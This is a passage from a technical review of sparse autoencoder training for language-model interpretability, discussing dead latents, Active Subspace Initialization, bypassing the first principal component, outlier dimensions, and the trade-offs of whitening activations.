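where p_i is the component's share of the variance. If four components share the variance equally, the effective rank is 4. They recommend whitening when it is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. Their table, which covers the worst layer of each of 19 models, supports half of this rule. Every layer above 2% had at most 1% dead latents after centering. Of the eight layers below it, five had between 21% and 73%, but the other three had under 3%. A low effective rank is therefore a reason to count dead latents after centering, which takes one batch of activations, before deciding to whiten.

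### Active Subspace Initialization

Another remedy changes the SAE's starting weights and leaves the data alone. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, proposed Active Subspace Initialization for SAEs on attention outputs, which vary mainly within part of the activation space. The method finds the top m principal components of the centered activations and puts them in a matrix V. It then draws random decoder directions d_j, projects each one onto these components,

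d_j ← V Vᵀ d_j,

and copies the results into the encoder. All latents then start in directions along which the activations actually vary. The loss is unchanged, and nothing has to be inverted later.

On attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, with about a million latents, this initialization reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%, but only when combined with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates only the latents with a nonzero gradient. At that size, the initialization alone left more dead latents than AuxK but reconstructed the activations better, which suggests that many of the latents AuxK revives contribute little. Wang and colleagues found that the initialization helped only marginally on activations that fill most of the space.

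The method also struggles when activations have very low effective rank. Simon and colleagues note that the default of m = 768 is far above the effective ranks of 3 to 31 in their affected layers, so one component still dominates the starting subspace. On Evo1, only m = 1 or 2 reduced the share of dead latents, and those values start every latent on one line or in one plane.

Initializing a TopK SAE in the top principal components also doesn't replace bypass, because PC1 is always among those components and the SAE presumably still builds tiles. Wang and colleagues excluded activations with extreme norms when they measured effective rank, so their figure of about 90% for the residual stream doesn't reflect massive activations.

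### What a dictionary without PC1 leaves out

A bypass SAE has no latent for PC1, so someone who reads only the latents will miss what PC1 contributes to the model's computation. That contribution can be essential. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the output of one early MLP block, the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 10.11 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Restoring the original value of p at the SAE's layer barely reduced the loss, so much of the damage happens in the layers between that block and the SAE.

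Research on outlier dimensions supports the same concern. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) confirms that removing two coordinates from BERT harms it on a range of language tasks. It also cites earlier work in which a model recovered fully if the coordinates were removed before fine-tuning. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 models fine-tuned on single tasks, a rule based only on the highest-variance outlier dimension came within 3% of the full model's performance on most tasks. The same rule failed on most tasks in BERT and Pythia-70M.

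Bypass preserves PC1. The model receives the original value, and the researcher has one number per token, which a circuit analysis can treat like any other latent. A standard TopK SAE usually replaces that number with dozens of latents that each cover part of its range and differ between runs, which doesn't describe PC1 any better.

How much remains unexplained depends on the model. In GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma models, a token's position almost fully determines the part of p that matters for prediction, as described earlier, so a latent would have little left to describe. This is not true of Qwen and the larger Pythia models, so the objection holds for them. In these models, p carries information that no one has yet interpreted, and bypass leaves it uninterpreted.

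The latents can also lose information that PC1 shares with other directions. In Gemma-2-9B, a linear model explained 97% of the variance in log position from the full activations, but only 68% without PC1. In Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 made no difference. The probing results suggest that removing PC1 preserves topic and sentiment information, but the probed models had no task-specific fine-tuning. For a fine-tuned model, it would be sensible to check first whether p alone predicts the task's labels.

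Researchers who want to keep PC1 in the dictionary can use a magnitude penalty, which makes the important latents reproducible without removing any directions. If extreme tokens have already been excluded, PC1 may be ordinary variation with its own dense latents, in which case there is little reason to bypass it.

### Whether whitening amplifies noise

Whitening keeps every direction but may give some of them too much weight. If one component has a thousandth of another's variance, full whitening scales it up about 32 times as much. Simon and colleagues note that the high-variance directions may hold more of the structure worth decomposing. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that their SAEs spend some capacity on noise.

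This concern applies fully only if the training loss is computed on the whitened activations. Sarawatula and Klindt describe inverting the transformation before they compute the reconstruction loss. If so, errors are weighted exactly as in ordinary training, and whitening changes only the starting point, the course of training and, for ReLU, the sparsity penalty. Yet they attribute the lower fidelity to whitening, which they say gives all directions equal importance. That would be true only of a loss on whitened activations. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and which one is correct affects how far their results apply to other implementations.

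The better probing scores suggest that some low-variance components are useful, not just noise. But the smallest components are the hardest to estimate. For Gemma-2-2B, Sarawatula and Klindt estimated 2,304 variances from 32,768 activations. Even if all the true variances were equal, estimates from a sample of that size would range from about 0.54 to 1.6 times the true value.

A larger ε or partial whitening limits the amplification. Both are easy to justify in a language model, where centering already prevents most deaths and bypass handles PC1 with fewer drawbacks. In Evo1, some equalization is needed to keep latents alive, but 4,092 components share the last 1% of the variance. A count of captured biological concepts, like the one for ESM3, could show whether the live latents represent biology or noise, which a count of live latents can't.
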